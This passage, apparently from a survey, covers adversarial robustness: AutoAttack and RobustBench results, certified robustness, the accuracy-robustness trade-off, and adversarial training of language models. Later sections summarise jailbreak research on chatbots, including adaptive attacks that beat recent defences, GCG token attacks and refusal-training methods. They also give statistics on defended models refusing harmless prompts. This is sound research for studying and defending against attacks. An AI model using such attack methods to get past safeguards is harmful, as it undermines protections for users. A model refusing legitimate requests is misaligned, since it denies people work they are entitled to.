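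Croce and Hein found a real case of this. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack that used the ordinary loss, but only 41.16% under an attack that used a loss they had designed to be unaffected by the scale of the scores. The new loss divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.

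AutoAttack runs four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the ordinary loss.
2. The same search with the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. A search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. A random search that uses only the network's scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 tries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published networks that don't use randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

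The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one. One network had 89.48% accuracy under AutoAttack's first attack and 0% under its second. Another kept its clean accuracy of 79.28% under the third, but the random search reduced it to 20.44%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that lists the accuracy of published networks under AutoAttack. A separate column gives the lowest figure that any attack has produced. These are some of the steps in its CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 budget:

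| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES (budget slightly smaller) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Training with extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
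| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, added to the network above | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Much of the progress since 2019 came with more data and larger networks. The last row differs because it uses MeanSparse, a step added to a network after training. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with that average. This is meant to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also makes the network's response flat around those averages, so the slope there carries no information.

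An attack that allows for the flat regions lowers the 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the unmodified network. People still often quote the higher figure as the record, and *VanillaBench* listed it as the most robust result in 2026. Adding MeanSparse to an earlier network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack cut it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, the network with MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench gives it 42.25%, below the original network's 42.66%. The gain disappeared in all three cases, so it most likely came from masking.

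The best supported record is therefore 73.71%. The CIFAR-10 list that *VanillaBench* used contained 98 robust networks, none of them from after 2024.

### How far more computing power could go

If larger networks and more images produced these gains, still larger ones might finish the job. Two studies tried to estimate the cost.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a curve to the best result at each level of compute. Robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01, so ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 70% to 71.6%. The experiments covered only a hundredfold range of compute and used at most a million synthetic images. The curve also can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually pass 100%.

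Bartoldson and colleagues used a formula that allows for a ceiling:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss under attack, N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but E does not depend on the size of either. Less realistic synthetic images make B and E larger.

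According to the formula, the previous best network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network.

But it predicts that, in the long run, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as its best network needed. Both studies suggest that, in practice, current methods cannot close the gap through scale alone.

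To find out what the ceiling might mean, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, try to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. If they had classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%.

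The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few raters had recognised the labelled class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced an image that looked like another class, and most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The usual threat model is based on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows, which is apparently false for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels when the target is a robust network. If a classifier kept the old label for such an image, the benchmark would count its answer as correct even though the image now looks like something else.

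Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human robust accuracy to 96.46%. Those images therefore explain only about six of the 26 points by which the network falls short of 100%. The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ceiling was found by extending a curve far beyond the data and the human score comes from three people who worked on the project.

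### Proofs by adding noise

To establish that a boundary is far away, researchers need certified robustness, a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given input. Attacks cannot establish this, however many researchers try. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists.

Randomized smoothing can provide proofs for any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and returns the class that the original classifier gives most often. Let pA be the probability of the most common class on a noisy copy and pB the probability of the runner-up. The combined answer then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

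R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula works because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, pA can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) for any classifier. In the example, a move of 0.32 could reduce pA from 0.9 to 0.74 and raise pB from 0.1 to 0.26. The guarantee ends at a distance of 0.64, where both could reach 0.5.

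The worst case is a flat boundary, so for a linear classifier the formula gives the exact margin. The cat picture has a score of 2 and an ℓ2 margin of 2. With σ = 0.5, the scores of its noisy copies have a standard deviation of 0.5, so pA = Φ(4) = 0.99997 and R = 0.5 × 4 = 2.

In practice, pA has to be estimated, and Prach and Lampert note that smoothing usually needs several thousand predictions for each input. If 1,000 noisy copies are all classified as "cat", we can be 99.9% confident only that pA is above 0.993, which certifies a radius of 1.23 instead of 2. If 100,000 copies are all classified as "cat", the radius is about 1.9. Adding more noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy pictures.

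An ℓ2 guarantee gives little protection against small changes spread over every pixel. A radius of 0.64 covers a shift of about 2.9/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, well below the usual limit of 8/255.

### Proofs from the network itself

A second approach restricts the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. A network g is 1-Lipschitz if its list of scores never moves further than its input does:

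‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂

Designers keep a network's output from moving farther than its input by imposing the same limit on every layer. When the input moves by ε, the top score can fall by ε/√2 while another rises by the same amount, so its lead can shrink by at most √2·ε. At the customary budget of 36/255, or 0.141, a lead above 0.2 in one ordinary prediction proves that no input change within the budget can alter the result.

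Prach and Lampert reached 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget, without extra images. The same design reached 93.2% clean accuracy when they trained it for accuracy alone. The budget is also very small, since an ℓ2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by about two thirds of one brightness level.

The restriction on the layers doesn't seem to be what limits these networks. Prach and Lampert trained one to near-perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even for much larger changes, but this robustness did not carry over to new images. Doubling the amount of training data added about five points of certified accuracy. They also found that CIFAR-10 contains much information too faint for a robust classifier to use. When they removed the 512 directions in which the pictures vary most, only 2% of the variation remained, yet an ordinary network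 still reached about 85% accuracy. These faint differences resemble the 9,000 weak pixels in the cat example.

Bound propagation works directly with ℓ∞ budgets. It starts with a range for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculates the range of values that each layer could produce. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, this certifies the prediction. For the cat picture with a budget of 8/255, the score ranges from −1.14 to 5.14, so the prediction is not certified, which is correct because an attack exists.

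For a linear classifier these ranges are exact, but in a deeper network they can be far too wide. Suppose a network computes the cat score twice and then subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the simplest form of bound propagation treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −6.28 to 6.28. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, so the method often proves nothing about a large network trained in the ordinary way. More elaborate versions track some of the dependencies between values, but they take more computation.

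Developers can instead train a network to keep its ranges narrow. RobustBench includes a five-layer network of this kind, with a proved accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The networks at the top of the leaderboard appear more than twice as robust, but we don't know how much of their lead a better attack would remove.

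On simpler data, training for proofs sacrifices much less accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for proofs, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. It had a proved accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, the highest of the MNIST networks in their comparison.

### Why guarantees for text cover so little

The mathematics of all three methods also applies to a language model's embeddings. But a guarantee for every embedding within a certain distance doesn't correspond to any natural set of sentences, because most points in that region represent no word and a harmless-looking paraphrase may lie far outside it.

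Certification can also deal with words directly, for example by listing the allowed substitutes for each word and proving that no combination changes the answer. With five substitutes for each word of a 20-word sentence, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions. Bound propagation can cover them all at once by using a range for each word that is wide enough to include every substitute's embedding. The proof holds only for those substitutions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds a sentence, changes the word order or translates the text.

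A discrete form of smoothing hides most of the words in a text at random, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many such samples. It needs no list of substitute words. Suppose a text has 100 words, each sample keeps 10 of them, and there are two classes. If an attacker replaces one word, 90% of the samples don't contain it, so at most 10% of the votes can change. If the attacker replaces six words, 52% of the samples are still untouched, and the result is guaranteed to stay the same only if the winning class originally had at least about 98% of the votes. With seven replaced words, more than half the votes could change, so no result can be guaranteed.

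Keeping more words in each sample would make the classifier more accurate but weaken the guarantee. If each sample keeps half the words, replacing even one word could change half the votes. Someone writing a jailbreak can replace all 100 words. It is also unclear what to certify, because a chatbot's answer is a long sequence of tokens rather than one of two classes.

### Fixed prompts and persistent attackers

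Tests of language models therefore depend on attacks. Many use a fixed set of prompts written before the defence existed, so they measure only how well it handles old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for the majority.

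Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured the gap under controlled conditions in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. In the fixed test, each request came as one prepared prompt. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote up to ten prompts for each request and could read the replies. The same classifier judged the answers in both tests.

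Their own defence has two layers. It marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder about safety, and then the model reviews its own answer in a fresh context before releasing it. These are the attack success rates:

| | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

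Across these and two simpler defences, the attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when the attacker could try again. On Qwen, the layered defence reduced successful attacks by a factor of 3.5 in the fixed test, but by a factor of only about 1.7 against the persistent attacker.

Most of this gap comes from making more attempts rather than from learning from the model's replies. In a sample of 100 requests to the defended Qwen model, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11. An attacker with ten attempts who never saw the replies succeeded on 41, and one who did see them succeeded on 48, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The actual figure of 45% suggests that some requests are much harder to get through than others. An attack success rate therefore means little unless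 we know how many attempts the attacker had.

Fixed tests can also hide differences between defences. On Llama, attacks succeeded against the two simpler defences at similar rates in the fixed test, 7.0% and 8.0%, but at 31.3% and 16.3% when the attacking model had ten attempts. These figures are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve, since the attacking model was small and had only ten tries. Both target models were also small, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

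The layered defence also made the models refuse more harmless prompts. On a set of safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Refusals of the matching harmful prompts were already high and rose by only 1.5 points on each model. The defence therefore added many wrong refusals and very few correct ones on these prompts, although Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that it moved the line between safe and unsafe requests without making the models refuse indiscriminately.

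## What robust classifiers lose in accuracy, and whether their categories match human ones

The layered defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested made language models refuse harmless prompts more often. Similarly, image classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures after adversarial training. Papers that propose a robust classifier seldom report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training, so readers can't see how much accuracy it lost.

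*VanillaBench* supplies the missing comparison for 186 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. It sets the clean accuracy of each one against that of an ordinarily trained network of the same design. For about half of them, no published figure existed for the exact design, so it used a similar one. The last column compares the ten most robust networks in each group with the median ordinary classifier on a public leaderboard. Gaps are in percentage points:

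| Images and budget | Robust networks | Mean gap, same or similar design | Mean gap, same design only | Gap for the ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 5.05 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 15.13 |

The 17.47 for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. *VanillaBench* compares the most robust CIFAR-100 network (75.13% clean accuracy) with a reference of 95.34%, the same figure it uses for a substitute design on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The 13.96 from exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten networks.

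The comparison also makes the loss in accuracy look too small because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks trained on additional data, which the ordinary networks of the same design generally did not have. A few robust networks match their ordinary counterparts or beat them by at most 0.40 points.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks misclassify 6.35% of unaltered images on average, while the best ordinary classifier misclassifies 0.5%, a gap of 5.85 points. But these ten are more accurate on unaltered images than most other robust networks, and the average gap for all 98 robust networks is 12.01 points. If robustness always reduced accuracy at a fixed rate, the most robust networks should have lost the most accuracy.

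### An argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the data itself can create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In their example, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and indicates the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted very slightly towards the correct class.

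Suppose 10,000 weak features each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The sign of a single weak feature gives the correct class only 51% of the time. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature's average from +0.03 to −0.03, making the weak features indistinguishable from those of the other class. The same change only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94.

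A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better on unaltered inputs, it has to trust the weak features when they contradict the strong one. This limits its robust accuracy:

1. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of unaltered inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of inputs, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts.
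2. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier has no way to tell these from natural conflicts, so it again sides with the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and is now wrong.
3. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

The remaining 5% of inputs can't raise this limit. After the attack, all their features point to the wrong class, so a classifier could get them right only by making mistakes on ordinary inputs, and those mistakes would count toward the same 1%.

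If the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1 − p). For example, when p is 95%, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. The theorem holds for every classifier, even with unlimited data.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the networks had only a few MNIST digits to learn from, but reduced it when the training sets were larger. They took this as a sign that the drop in accuracy doesn't come from a shortage of data. This evidence is weaker than the theorem, because robust learning may need far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

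### The case against an unavoidable cost

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap in the way this example requires. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier could then compare an input with every possible image and choose the class of the closest one. It would never be wrong on an unaltered image. A change smaller than r couldn't fool it either, because the altered image would still be less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others.

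Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images from different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two such images had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels. By their argument, a perfect classifier could withstand changes of up to half that distance, about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual budget. In the other datasets, the classes were also more than twice the budget apart after the researchers excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. They concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods.

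But the measurement can't rule out the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described. If we drew 50,000 examples from their distribution, with 10,000 weak features each, the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, about 70 times the 0.06 by which the attacker can change each feature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single feature, and among 10,000 noisy features, at least one is almost certain to differ a lot. The dataset would therefore look well separated even though no classifier could be both accurate and robust on it.

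Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular datasets, not all possible images. Some classes are probably closer together than their figures suggest, since the attacks in Bartoldson and colleagues' test made a few images look like a different class.

Their training results are more persuasive. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of its training images and 93.81% of test images correctly, while an adversarially trained one got 99.84% and 83.51%. The robust network therefore fit the training data accurately, but what it learned carried over less well to new images.

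Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, this raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from about 92% to 94%, compared with 96.66% for the best ordinary network. Its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 54% to 62%. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved the clean accuracy of the robust networks by less than two points, so most of the gap between them and ordinary networks remained.

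The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has since added support for their view. From Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network, clean accuracy rose by more than six points and robust accuracy by almost 30. Much of the early loss must have come from too little data and weaker methods, since a loss fixed by the images themselves would not have shrunk. For a given network and dataset, though, developers still have to choose between clean accuracy and robustness, as Zhang and colleagues found when they varied the weight on robustness in TRADES. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle.

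Newer theory suggests that the conflict can become small under favourable conditions. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the most accurate boundary between two classes with the boundary that is best under attack. If the classifier can draw any boundary, the distance between the two is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. They contrast their result with earlier work on simple classifiers, and describe Tsipras and colleagues' example as being about linear classifiers. However, the 19% limit is not restricted to linear classifiers.

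The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Morris and colleagues keep the number of input values fixed while the budget shrinks, and assume the probability of each class changes smoothly with the input. In the other example, a small budget is dangerous because there are so many weak features and the strong one jumps between two values.

The new theorem also requires an enormous amount of data. The number of examples grows as (1/ε) to the power Cd, where d is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this gives a number with almost 7,000 digits even with C = 1.5. Real images have far more structure than the theorem assumes, so this number doesn't predict how much data they would require, but we also can't use the theorem to determine how small the loss of accuracy could be in practice.

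### Features that are real but fragile

If photographs contain weak features like these, an adversarial example may add genuine evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people don't notice, rather than exploiting a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made this claim precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, where y is the correct class, written as +1 or −1. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A fragile feature (they call it "non-robust") is useful on ordinary images but not robust.

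They tested the idea by training a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class for it, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

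The new network learned something useful about real cats from the alterations, which suggests they were not meaningless noise. When the new labels were random, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%.

A second version of the experiment tests whether the result came from faint traces of human-visible features that the alterations may also have added. It gives every image of one class the same wrong label, so that all dogs become "cats", for example. Anything the network learns from visible shapes then leads it to the wrong answer on the test. The network still got 43.7% of the test images right, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify the classes.

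Fragile features also help explain why an altered image that fools one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by images altered to fool the original network.

Not every adversarial example works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues noted. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds by training four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. If a change to an image fools the original network but hardly affects the copies, it probably exploits a quirk of that one network, which they call a bug. They created such images and then slightly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them. About 86% went back to their original class, while images from an ordinary PGD attack kept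 the wrong class 95% of the time.

Very small attacks on ordinary networks often relied on bugs, and larger ones mostly on fragile features. Adversarial training protected against both. Fixing the bugs removes nothing useful, but fragile features carry real information about the classes, so a network that stops using them can become less accurate.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on those images had produced a fairly robust network. In the repeat, robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile features, so filtering the data once evidently does not replace attacking the network throughout training.

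### When a classifier ignores changes that matter

Robust accuracy is the right standard only if no change within the perturbation budget alters what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite of the usual adversarial error, where what the picture shows changes but the classifier's output stays the same. They call this excessive invariance.

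Training a classifier to resist pixel changes can make it ignore changes that matter to people, because pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird plainly visible. A classifier that keeps the same label under every change of that size would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

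To measure the problem, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits. For each one, a program looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it, as far as the budget allowed. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then classified the results. With a budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, at least 70% of them agreed on a new class for 21% of the program's images. With a budget of 0.4, the figure was 37% for the program's images and 88% for the handmade ones.

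One of the classifiers they tested came with a proof that its accuracy was at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time, and on the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same.

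Robust networks also agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. When people assigned a new class to an image altered within a budget of 0.3, the undefended network gave that class 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained one never did. These percentages come from a small number of images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

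High robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore less impressive than it looks, even when it is proven. The usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is about a tenth as large, and the problem seems smaller there, since only some of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid looked like another class.

### Whether robust classifiers share human categories

There is good evidence that networks that no longer rely on patterns invisible to people classify pictures more as people do, in some respects. Tsipras and colleagues calculated which pixels most affected a network's loss. For ordinary networks, the result looked like noise, but for adversarially trained ones it followed the edges of objects. They also attacked both kinds of network, allowing much larger changes to the pictures than those used in adversarial training. The altered pictures that fooled robust networks often looked like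 the new class, while those that fooled ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the original.

Tal Golan and colleagues compared classifiers with people more directly in 2020, using images designed to make two classifiers disagree. When one had ordinary training and the other adversarial training, people tended to agree with the robust one. Other groups have used robust networks to design images that predictably change what people see or how cells in a monkey's visual cortex respond.

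Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. From many such images, they estimated the number of independent directions in which images classified as cats can vary. Their measure is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance in one direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, it equals 10.

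Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary along about 10 dimensions. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class vary along about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, so almost any picture lies close to one the network would confidently call a cat. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the images for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable, but those for most other classes still looked like noise.

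Part of this fall may come from the 90% cut-off. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about real photographs they classify correctly, so the cut-off is much stricter for them than for ordinary networks.

Reznik and colleagues compared four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at 4/255, on eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and garbage truck. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier labeled the image as, for example, a lion and the other labeled it as a race car. The generator was trained on real photographs, so its images contained object-like shapes instead of noise. The search produced 1,008 images, three for every combination of classifiers and classes.

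Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Every image received ten judgements. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6–51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other nine people who judged an image matched a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people agreed or where people said they were certain.

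These results sound worse for the classifiers than they are. On each image, two classifiers gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of the two, so exactly one classifier agreed with each judgement. The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, however good they were. If two classifiers each agree with people on 99% of pictures, a search for pictures on which the two disagree will find the rare exceptions, and both will score 50% if the mistakes are evenly shared.

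One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. In the real data, none of the four scored clearly higher than the rest. The results show that all four make confident mistakes that people don't make, and that none is clearly closer to human judgement, but they don't show how common the mistakes are.

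The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images, so nothing forced their average to 50%. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, and the best classifier did so 73.2% of the time. Two people who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. The 14-point difference between this figure and the classifiers' average is well outside the margin of error (11.9 to 16.0 points). It does not describe ordinary photographs, because the images were chosen to divide robust classifiers. The 17 classifiers may also share weaknesses with the original four.

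Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones were no closer to human judgement, although a sample this small could hide a modest link. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinarily trained networks on these images, so we can't tell whether adversarial training moved the classifiers' categories closer to human ones, as the comparison by Golan and colleagues suggests, or by how much.

Both sets of findings fit how adversarial training works. It penalises a network for changing its answer within a small distance of each training photograph, which discourages the use of patterns too faint for people to see. But the training objective doesn't directly constrain the network's answers on pictures far from any training photograph, such as a generated blend of a dog and a lion, and people still classify many of those pictures consistently.

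## Adversarial training applied to language models

Adversarial training of an image classifier covers the inputs within a small distance of each training image, but no such distance works for text. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) treats attacks on chatbots as a separate problem, in which the attacker may send any input and succeeds if the model produces a particular kind of output.

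The goal of training changes too. An image classifier should keep giving the correct label, but a harmful request has no single correct response, because a model can refuse in many ways and many different texts would count as a harmful answer. The goal for a language model is to make harmful answers unlikely whatever the input.

Adversarial training for text was at first much closer to the image version. Takeru Miyato and colleagues (2017) trained text classifiers on slightly altered word embeddings, and Chen Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB (2020) extended this to larger pretrained models such as BERT. Both kept the label fixed and used the method mainly to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text.

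### The shared objective

Most of the methods for chatbots use one objective and differ in where they search for the worst case. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal and a harmful answer. An attack searches a set of allowed changes for the version x′ that makes the harmful answer most likely. Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Towards refusal:** −log P(refusal | x′)
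- **Away from harm:** log P(harmful answer | x′), or a variant of it
- **Ordinary ability:** −log P(good answer | ordinary request)

P(answer | input) is the probability that the model writes that answer given the input. The attack targets a specific harmful answer, whereas PGD on images usually just raises the loss on the correct class.

Without the third term, the easiest solution is to refuse every request, just as a classifier can resist every attack by always answering "yes". The ordinary requests often come from UltraChat, a large collection of general conversations. They teach the model to keep answering everyday questions but give it little practice with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

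### Searching over tokens

R2D2, the training method in *HarmBench*, searches over real text using GCG, an attack that appends tokens to a request and keeps changing them to make the harmful answer more likely. GCG takes about 20 minutes per request on a model with seven billion weights. Running it from scratch for eight requests in each of 500 training steps would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

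R2D2 avoids most of this computation by reusing its attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 altered requests. At each training step it picks eight of them, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and updates the model's weights. Since the model changes only slightly between steps, an old attack is a good starting point for a new one. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

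Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, previously the most robust model against GCG. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the whole request. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which rates conversations, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

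The loss was larger than that small drop suggested. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 harmless requests, such as a request for a story, in the same style as HarmBench's harmful ones. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them.

### Searching over embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues' own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), changes the embeddings instead of the tokens. It adds a vector δᵢ to each token's embedding, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, and finds the worst vectors in ten gradient steps, much as PGD does for images. They set ε to a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings, such as 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, but this doesn't matter during training.

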